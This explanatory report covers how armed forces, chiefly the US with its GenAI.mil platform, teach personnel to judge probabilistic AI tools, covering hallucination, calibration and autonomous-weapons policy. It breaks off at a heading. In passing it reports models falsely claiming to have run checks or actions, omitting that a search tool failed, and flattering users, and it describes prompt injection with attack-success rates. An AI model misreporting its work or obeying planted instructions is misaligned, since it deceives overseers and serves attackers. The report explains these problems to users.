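# Teaching military personnel when to use probabilistic AI tools and when not to

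## What the tools are and who in uniform uses them

Probabilistic AI tools are computer programs whose output is an estimate, which may be wrong even when the program works as its makers intended. Armed forces use them to draft documents, search photographs for vehicles, predict which spare parts will run short and steer weapons. Specialists did most of this work until December 2025, when the US Department of Defense opened a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil to a workforce of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Some of them already used chatbots at home and some had hardly used one, but all of them now have to decide, task by task, whether to use the platform. Military schools, trainers and rule-writers have to work out how to teach them to decide well. Most of the public evidence on this teaching comes from the United States, so outsiders know much less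 about how other forces handle it.

### Four kinds of military AI

A pocket calculator gives the same correct answer to the same sum every time. None of the tools below is guaranteed to do this, and they fall short in different ways.

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces an answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. At each step it computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next and usually picks one partly at random, so two officers who type the same question can get different answers. These probabilities measure how likely each piece of text is to come next, not how likely the finished answer is to be true.

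Image recognition programs label pictures. The program compares a picture with patterns it learned from labelled examples and gives each possible label a score, such as 0.87 for "truck". The same picture will normally get the same score every time, so the uncertainty is in how often the label is wrong. Someone has to choose the score at which the program raises an alert, and a lower setting catches more trucks but also mistakes more barns for trucks.

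A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when its targets are rare. Suppose an analyst runs a detector over 10,000 patches of desert, 20 of which contain a vehicle. The detector finds 90% of the vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty patches. It will flag 18 vehicles and about 100 empty patches, so only about 15% of its alerts will be correct.

Forecasting tools estimate future quantities. The Defense Logistics Agency, which runs much of the US military's supply chain, wants to use them to spot shortages early because some weapon parts take two to five years to procure and produce, as its chief information officer explained in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). A useful forecast gives a range and a probability, such as a 90% chance that the force will need between 30 and 50 pumps in a year. If the force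 then needs 60, the planner would need a record of many forecasts to tell whether the tool is poor or the year was unusual.

Weapon guidance is the oldest of the four. The seeker in a homing missile takes noisy readings of a target's position many times a second, and a computer combines them into a best estimate and steers towards it. Much guidance software contains no machine learning, though some newer munitions use image recognition for the last stretch of flight. Engineers also describe a weapon's accuracy in terms of probability, using "circular error probable", the radius of the circle around the aim point inside which half the rounds land. An autonomous weapon system goes beyond guidance because, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In either case, the person who fires cannot review the computer's output before the weapon acts on it.

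Language models pose the widest training problem of the four because nearly everyone now has one. A missile crew uses one system for one task, under people who know how it behaves. A supply sergeant may use a chatbot for a memo and then for a question about contract law, probably without any figure for its accuracy on either.

### Doctrine, policy, training and education

Armed forces have several ways of shaping what their people do with a tool, and civilians tend to blur them together.

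Doctrine is a force's published principles for how it operates, which guide action but leave room for judgement. For example, the US joint publication on targeting describes the targeting cycle, in which a force finds, assesses, approves, strikes and reviews a target, but a commander with good reason may depart from this sequence. Policy leaves less room for judgement because it consists of binding rules. For example, the Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, a service-wide message from January 2026, permits marines to use GenAI.mil but prohibits them from putting classified information into it.

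Training teaches people to perform a known task to a standard. A photograph in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) shows an Air Force captain teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor in July 2026 to build AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a series of steps. Education prepares people for problems that have no written procedure. Much of it takes place in the schools and colleges that officers and non-commissioned officers attend during their careers, known as professional military education. At the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, for example, majors spend most of a year studying history and arguing over plans.

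The distinction matters because these methods address different mistakes. A service can forbid its people to paste medical records into a chatbot and check afterwards whether they obeyed. But an order can't settle whether a particular summary left out the one paragraph of a report that mattered, so the force depends on what the user knows.

### GenAI.mil

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a single model, Google's Gemini for Government. It first appeared to Pentagon employees as a pop-up on their screens, and some suspected a cybersecurity test until posters and an email from Secretary Pete Hegseth assured them that it was real (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). In the email, Hegseth told everyone to use AI every day and said "it should be your teammate" (quoted in Lopez,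 *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, the rollout came without training or technical guidance, and some users struggled to balance the tool's output against their own judgement. The department now offers free live and recorded training for each model on the platform.

Besides chatting, users of the platform can upload files, save their conversations, search the web and run longer research tasks, as MeriTalk reported when the Marine Corps adopted it. The platform also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in documents the user supplies and passes them to the language model with the question. By April 2026 the workforce had built about 100,000 agents on the platform.

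On 31 August 2026 the department added two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, a version of xAI's model sold under the name Starshield AI. Officials had also planned to include Anthropic's Claude. DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* traced its absence to a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the product for any lawful purpose. Lopez suggested that the three available models give users a first, second and third opinion. This is partly true, but models that learned from much of the same public text can share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts.

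All three models may handle controlled unclassified information. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes this as sensitive government information that is not classified but still requires specific safeguards. The department cleared the models for Impact Level 5, the highest of its cloud system grades for unclassified data. The Marine Corps message rules out classified information, personally identifiable information and protected health information. A second Marine Corps message, *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual*, requires a privacy assessment and a separate approval for each use of personal or health data, whatever clearance the platform has.

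Secret and top-secret work runs on separate networks. In May 2026 the department approved AI from eight companies for those networks (Breaking Defense, 2026), and officials intend to deploy the most advanced commercial models across them.

Rules about what data users can give an AI tool do not fully cover the sensitivity of its output. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom imagined a logistics staff that gives a model its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone then asks which units are most likely to have readiness problems over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of the force's weak points, which is more sensitive than any of the documents used to produce it. The case is hypothetical and Lee sells security products, but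 the mechanism is plausible.

#### How many people use it

The Pentagon counted 1.1 million unique users of GenAI.mil at the start of February 2026 (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*) and more than 1.2 million in April (DefenseScoop). By the beginning of July the total was almost 1.7 million (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Growth then seems to have slowed sharply, since the Department of War still gave the figure as "over 1.7 million" when it announced Grok at the end of August.

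These totals include people who tried the platform only once. Regular use is harder to determine because officials contradict one another. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI every day (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September, his deputy James Mazol told a conference that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026).

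One day after Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, claimed up to 2 million users a week, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Graham (2026) has a slightly higher figure in its headline, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. A weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever logged in, so unless several hundred thousand people joined overnight, the two officials were counting different things. Mazol's numbers seem safer to use because he separated people who had tried the platform from people who rely on it.

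#### What it replaced

The military had chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory had built NIPRGPT for the unclassified network, and other personnel used the Army's CamoGPT or AskSage. NIPRGPT had file upload, saved chats and retrieval from documents. The Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* recommended NIPRGPT for complex emails, policy drafts and computer code, and warned of a waiting list.

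The Air Force chose to replace NIPRGPT with GenAI.mil, which the Navy made mandatory for its users. The Army kept some of its older models available. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, continued developing its own assistant, Ask Hamilton. The Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, is moving the contents of GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil.

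The size of this change depends on how many people used AI before GenAI.mil, which is disputed. Michael, Mazol and Stanley all put the number at about 80,000, which would make the growth roughly twentyfold. *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*, from SOAA, an advocacy group for special operations forces, put NIPRGPT's users alone at about 700,000, which would make the growth about two and a half times. The two figures may count different things, such as accounts and regular users, but the official one makes the new platform's growth look larger. If the higher figure is nearer the truth, a good part of the workforce came to GenAI.mil with habits formed on an older tool.

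#### What people do with it

Most of the examples officials give are office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions and a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of the 200 it would once have taken. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told an AI conference in Virginia in November 2026 that an agent his team built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. Army recruiters have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which uses approved Army guidance to identify which waiver an applicant needs. The time savings are the officials' own figures, and they don't show how many errors the faster reports contained or who found them.

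Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat, for which the military has other software, such as the Maven Smart System. But the Department of War lists planning and logistics among the intended uses of ChatGPT Mil, and an OpenAI official suggested to Nextgov that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, might use it to streamline planning. This paperwork is not fully separate from combat, because people in dangerous places may later act on a movement plan that a staff officer drafted with a chatbot.

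### Other armed forces

Other countries have comparable programmes but have published far less detail about them. France's Ministry of the Armed Forces offers its staff GenIAl, a generative assistant on the ministry's internal network, and in January 2026 it announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral AI. The French programme has a similar purpose to GenAI.mil, but France has put more emphasis on keeping the technology under national control.

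Israel's best-documented project is an intelligence tool. In March 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the signals intelligence corps, Unit 8200, had built a language model from intercepted Palestinian communications so that analysts could question it about people under surveillance. The reporters could not establish whether the unit had put it into service. A wrong answer from such a tool could cast suspicion on a named person, a far more serious error than a clumsy job description produced by the same underlying technology.

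### The choice a user faces

Michael compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, saying the department has policies on what people may search for and can have the same policies for a chatbot. The comparison is a sound guide to permitted use, but it is less help to a user who has followed every rule and has to judge whether a fluent, plausible answer is right. Michael said in June that 50,000 people had signed up for training on the platform, about one for every thirty users, and that there was a waiting list.

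In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that service members have to understand the limitations of AI systems and recognise when handing a decision to a machine may be inappropriate. Few people in any armed force would disagree with that aim, but it is harder to say what a particular sergeant or major with a deadline needs to know to choose well between using the tool and leaving it alone.

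## How next-token prediction works and where it misleads

Introductions to chatbots often say that the program only predicts the next word. This is a roughly accurate description of the mechanism, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. Some decide that the tool is useless for anything factual. Others take "predicts" to mean that the program has weighed the evidence and forecast what is true. Military personnel can avoid both mistakes by learning how the program gets from a question to an answer, which involves only a little arithmetic.

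### How a model writes a sentence

Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model works with. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name or a long number breaks into several. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word has one. This is probably partly because such a model receives the word in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. Serial numbers and grid references break into chunks too, which is one reason to check them digit by digit.

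The tokens then pass through a large network of adjustable numbers, which produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, often more than 100,000. A formula called softmax turns the scores into conditional probabilities. Each one is the probability that a token comes next, given all the text so far, including the user's question. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

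Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to 100%. It also has a setting called temperature, written T, which divides every score first:

probability of a token = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

Suppose the model has to continue "The convoy left the depot at", and the only candidates are "dawn", with a score of 2, "noon", with 1, and "dusk", with 0. At a temperature of 1, raising e to each score gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "dawn" is therefore 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 67%.

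| Word | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dawn | 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| noon | 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| dusk | 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

(Some columns add up to 99% or 101% because of rounding.) The program now samples, meaning it picks a word at random according to these probabilities. At a temperature of 1, if a hundred officers asked for the same sentence, about 67 would get "dawn", about 24 would get "noon" and about 9 would get "dusk".

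Lowering the temperature makes the output more repeatable but not more accurate, because the scores stay the same. If the convoy actually left at noon, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 halves the number of officers who get the right answer. Most chat services set the temperature and don't show it to the user.

Each word the model picks becomes part of the text on which every later word depends. If it picks "noon" as a departure time, it may go on to mention the midday heat and a delay at the gate, because those details fit a noon departure. Researchers call this snowballing. Supporting detail in an answer can therefore come from an error rather than show that the answer is correct.

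### How training changes the probabilities

The scores come from training, which has several stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the network and penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. In the example, the penalty would have been 0.41 if the text had continued with "dawn" and 1.41 if it had continued with "noon". The developer repeatedly adjusts the network to lower the average penalty.

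A pretrained model continues text, but it's a poor assistant because it may continue a question with another question. So people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model further to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. But some raters will prefer an answer that agrees with them. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, warned in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that chatbots tend to give bad advice that fits the user's preferences, and that senior officers, who already get less honesty than they should, now have a "yes man" available at any time.

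Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass a test. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones, including their intermediate steps, more probable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this as training models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they respond.

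After these later stages, the model still outputs one token at a time using the same formula, but its probabilities now reflect what raters liked and what passed the tests. They no longer estimate what a typical author would have written next. This matters to anyone who hopes to read a probability as a measure of truth.

### A word's probability, the stated confidence and the truth

Suppose a model writes "The convoy almost certainly left at dawn," having given the word "dawn" a probability of 67%. The phrase "almost certainly" expresses a confidence of 95% or more. The chance that the convoy left at dawn depends on what the convoy did and what anyone knows about it, and might be 20% if nobody gave the model a movement log. People who call an AI tool "95% sure" often don't say which of these three probabilities they mean.

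A word's probability is also a poor measure of the probability the model assigns to the claim. "Dawn", "first light" and "sunrise" split the probability of a single meaning, so each can score low even when the model assigns a high probability to an early departure.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for written intelligence analysis, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%, "very likely" as 80 to 95% and "almost certain" as 95 to 99%. Britain's similar yardstick defines "likely" as 55 to 75%. The US directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the sources behind it. An analyst can therefore judge an attack very likely but report low confidence because the judgement rests on one informant.

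A chatbot generates the word "likely" by the same sampling as every other word, and the model learned it from novels, press releases and forum posts whose writers were not using the directive's definitions. A user can paste the official scale into the prompt and ask the model to follow it, and the result will look much more like an intelligence assessment. But only a record of outcomes can show whether the events it calls "very likely" happen 80 to 95% of the time.

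Statisticians call a forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. Language models can be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched the share of correct answers. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, the family of methods used in the later stages of training.

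Newer models also answer too readily, even when told how errors will be scored. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each question. Under one rule, declining to answer earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, so answering improved a model's expected score only if it had a better than 75% chance of being right. All four models scored lower than a program that declined every question would have, which means fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were correct. They also scored lower than such a program when declining earned 90%. The models did decline more often as the threshold rose, so they responded to their own uncertainty to some extent, but not enough. A user who writes "only answer if you are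 sure" can therefore expect some benefit, but shouldn't assume that the answers are certain.

### How errors add up

Staff products contain many statements, so a product can have a high chance of containing an error even when each statement is probably right. Suppose a chatbot writes a one-page summary with ten factual statements, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty statements, it falls to 36%. For a 95% chance that the ten-statement page has no errors, each statement would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

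Spot checks help less than people tend to assume. If the officer checks three of the ten statements and finds them correct, there is still only a 70% chance that the other seven are all correct.

Errors cluster, because a model that mistakes one unit for another may also get its commander, location and equipment wrong. At the same average error rate, clustered errors leave more pages entirely correct than independent errors would, but make the bad pages worse. Error rates also differ between single claims and whole answers. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports that OpenAI found about 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Another AI model did the grading, so both numbers are approximate. A reader who saw only the first figure would expect a bad answer about once in 125 tries, but the second implies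 about one in 17.

The same multiplication doesn't work well for tokens, though some critics use it to conclude that long answers must fail. If every token had a 99.9% chance of being right, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be entirely right only 37% of the time. But many tokens have several acceptable alternatives, and a model can write a wrong step, test it and correct it later. The calculation is a fair guide for separate facts that nothing later in the answer will correct.

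### Why models hallucinate

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or has no support in its sources. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked a leading open model to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Their explanation starts from an easier task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The researchers imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and prove that a model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

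writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the middle term is small, and pretraining tends to keep miscalibration small too. The minimum rate of wrong answers therefore depends mainly on how well the model can sort right answers from wrong ones. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort good spelling from bad and rarely misspells anything. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so if the training text never mentioned it, the model can only guess whether a date is right. Its sorting error rate is then 50%, and doubling that gives a very high minimum rate of wrong answers.

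To estimate how often this will happen, the researchers borrow a method from Alan Turing, who estimated how much of a population a sample had missed by counting the items that appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because capitals appear many times. By the same reasoning, a chatbot should be reliable on the broad provisions of the Geneva Conventions and unreliable on who commanded a particular logistics battalion in 2011.

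The proof assumes error-free training text. Real text contains many errors, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates may be higher. This line of work also defines "fact" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. An intelligence officer also has to worry about the opposite case, in which a model accurately reproduces its training text by repeating an adversary's false claim that has spread across the internet.

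Developers could use later training to reward a model for writing "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the problem persists because of how models are tested. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that sometimes declines to answer. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it more often declined to answer.

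Three of the four people who wrote the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, and a developer has an interest in blaming the way the industry scores models. But the paper's argument about incentives is simple enough to check by hand, and the results for models released since then are broadly consistent with it.

### How often current models get facts wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a test of 6,000 hard questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models gain a point for each right answer, lose one for each wrong answer and get zero for declining to answer, and the total is scaled to between −100 and 100. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, the best model scored 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the company's leaderboard in April 2026 with 33, and GPT-6 Astra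 led it in September with 44. Estimates of chatbots' factual knowledge made in 2025 are therefore likely to be too low now.

The same leaderboard publishes a "hallucination rate" that people often misread as the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Artificial Analysis calculates the rate only over questions that the model failed to answer correctly. In a newsletter, karozieminski reported a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. The model got 57% of the questions right. It gave a wrong answer to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of the whole test, and declined or half-answered the other 6%. When GPT-5.5 lacked the answer, it usually produced one anyway.

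A weak model can have a low rate of wrong answers when it lacks the right one. The lowest rate in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of questions correctly. Its overall score of 43 implies that it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or partly answered only about 9%.

Some newer models decline to answer less often than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 improved its score on the test by 7 points, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5.1, says that on factual questions without reference material, the model declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more right and more wrong answers, for a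 slightly lower net score. Anthropic's models aren't on GenAI.mil, but a service that replaces a model with a newer one shouldn't assume that the newer one will decline more often when uncertain.

OpenAI tests its models on conversations in which ChatGPT users had reported a factual error. It says that Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, but warns that the cases are unusually difficult and don't measure errors in everyday use. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". That benchmark seems to concern false statements by the model about its own capabilities, so it would be misleading to quote 4.2% as the share of facts that Astra gets wrong.

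These tests use hard questions, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often a tool will make mistakes on a routine memo. A GenAI.mil user who uploads the right document and asks a simple question should see far fewer errors.

### What retrieval, reasoning and tools repair

In the convoy example, retrieval-augmented generation might add the movement log entry "1205: convoy departed" to the user's question. Every probability then depends on that entry too, and "noon" rises from 24% to nearly 100%. Retrieval therefore helps with the one-off facts that pretraining handles worst, and with facts that have changed since training. Anthropic, for example, gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff for Fable 5.1, so the model has no information about an order from August unless someone supplies it.

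The search can still fetch the wrong passage or an outdated regulation, and the model can still contradict a document it has retrieved. An adversary can also plant instructions in a web page or file for the model to follow, a method known as prompt injection. OpenAI reports a test with 1,810 such attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but an armed force has to expect adversaries to try more than 15 times.

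A search may also fail without the user noticing. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted how often the final answer didn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers left this out ten times as often as Astra's. A user can protect against this by opening the cited source and finding the sentence that supports the claim, which takes less time than redoing the research.

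Reasoning steps fix a different kind of error. A reasoning model writes out intermediate text before it answers, and because each new token depends on everything before it, the model can build on its earlier steps. When Kalai and colleagues asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Reasoning steps are very useful for sums, schedules and logic, but they can't supply a missing fact. If a model invents a fuel figure and then reasons carefully from it, the answer will be wrong but look well supported.

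Comparing two answers to the same question can expose some guesses. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer twice, independently, then judge whether the two answers agreed and decline to answer if they didn't. This cut errors for all four models but also removed some right answers. A user can do much the same by asking again in a new conversation. If a model gives three different dates for the same person's birthday, that is strong evidence of guessing, but three identical answers are weaker evidence of truth, since a model that learned a popular mistake will repeat it every time.

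Tools such as calculators and database queries do some of the work without sampling. A calculator that receives the right figures returns the right total, but the model still chooses the figures and the formula and writes the account of what it did. In tests designed to provoke false reports, OpenAI found that models sometimes reported completing actions or checks they had never carried out, and that Sol did so four times as often as Astra. A calculation log is therefore better evidence that a calculation was run than the model's statement.

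Better search and reasoning won't remove the need for a model to decline some questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer, and that hallucinations aren't inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. Both points seem right. Kalai and colleagues show that it is easy to build a program that never hallucinates. It needs only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and it prints "I don't know" for everything else. Hardly anyone would use it, so the engineering problem is to build a tool that people want and that still declines most of the questions it can't answer.

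### "It only predicts the next token"

A common argument runs from the mechanism to a rule about use. Daitzman, in *When a Guess Becomes a Target*, an essay on language models near military targeting, wrote that such a model "does not know what is true. It generates what is likely." His main concern is that fluent software makes a guess look like a certainty, which is a reasonable thing to worry about. But people often stretch the point into a stronger argument:

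1. A language model produces its answers by predicting the next token.
2. A program that predicts likely text has no dependable connection with what is true.
3. Nobody should trust a program with facts unless it has such a connection.
4. So nobody should trust a language model with facts.

A language model produces its output one token at a time. The word "predicts" describes pretraining better than it describes the finished product, since later training rewarded answers that were correct or highly rated, but the distinction matters little.

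A model's training objective differs from what the trained model can do. Pretraining rewards anything in the network that lowers the penalty for poor predictions. In a worked fuel calculation, the token after the equals sign is usually the correct number, so a network that has learned the arithmetic will predict it better than one that has learned only that a number comes next. The claim that likely text has no dependable connection with truth is therefore misleading. Kalai and colleagues remark that, statistically, producing one word at a time is no more significant for a model than for a human speaker.

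There's good evidence that models trained to predict the next token can do more than repeat familiar text. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie no more than 186 apart, improving on the previous bound of 240. The training text could not have contained that proof. Results like these are a better guide to whether a model can do mathematics than its training objective is.

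A model's most likely answer is also likely to be true when many people have written the truth down or when the answer follows from something else. Mathematics, for example, has a structure that a network can learn and a checker can enforce. The connection between likely and true is weaker for isolated details and recent changes. A model can't infer a battalion commander's name that it has never encountered, because nothing else in the data implies it. On subjects where falsehoods are popular, the most likely answer can be a false one.

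Requiring a dependable connection is also too strict if it means requiring a guarantee. Commanders rely on outdated maps and on sources who sometimes lie. They manage because they have some idea how often each is wrong and can often check one against another. They usually don't know a language model's error rate for the question at hand, and the model usually doesn't show the hesitation that an honest human source would. These are better reasons for caution than the fact that it predicts tokens.

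Next-token prediction isn't the main cause of the errors. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't depend on it. A program that produced whole paragraphs at once, but had learned from the same text in the same statistical way, would have the same minimum error rate on birthdays. And a program that works token by token can produce "I don't know" as easily as any other sentence. A soldier who blames next-token prediction for the errors might mistakenly become less careful when a vendor announces a product that "goes beyond next-token prediction".

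The program writes well-documented facts and invented ones by the same process and in the same confident style, so careful wording and rich detail are poor reasons to believe an answer. The type of question is a better guide. Thousands of people have explained in writing how a mortar works, so an answer about that is more likely to be right. A soldier can check a total by recalculating it in a minute. Models tend to invent details such as paragraph numbers in regulations and names of points of contact, so the soldier should look these up.

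Burke argues that users need a keen understanding of their subject to catch hallucinations. That advice is hard for new lieutenants to follow, because they have the most reason to ask a chatbot about a regulation but are the least likely to notice a wrong answer. The most useful thing a chatbot can give them is probably the regulation's title, because they can check whether the regulation exists in a minute and read what it says in a few more.

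## Decision support, autonomous weapons and human judgement in targeting

A wrong paragraph number in a memo usually wastes a few minutes, but a similar error in targeting, where staffs choose what to attack, can kill people who have no part in the fighting. Much of the AI that armed forces use in targeting only makes recommendations, and US rules treat it very differently from a weapon. Public debate about the danger concentrates on weapons that choose their own targets.

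### How US policy classifies weapons

The main US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies a weapon by who selects the target. It defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for and destroys radar transmitters, arguably meets this definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning they choose their own targets but a person can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable. Guns that defend ships against incoming missiles can work this way, because a sailor could not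 approve each shot quickly enough.

A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose the moment to fire and steer the weapon. "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on.

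The operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to count. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't settle whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are still attacking the group that the operator selected or are selecting targets themselves.

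Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril, a US arms company, markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack, which meant the drones were being used as semi-autonomous weapons. The same drones could become autonomous weapons if procedures no longer required that approval.

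The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said the 2012 version didn't either, and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 directive doesn't use the phrase. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...", but doesn't define "appropriate". In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances.

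Under the US directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, and some operator-supervised defences against attacking missiles or drones are exempt. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the United States doesn't currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That seems too strong, because the directive sets out a procedure for approving one.

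Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2023 definition had dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change makes little difference because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person.

These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis in July, so an instructor who teaches from the 2023 text should check whether a newer one has replaced it.

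#### Decision support falls outside the directive

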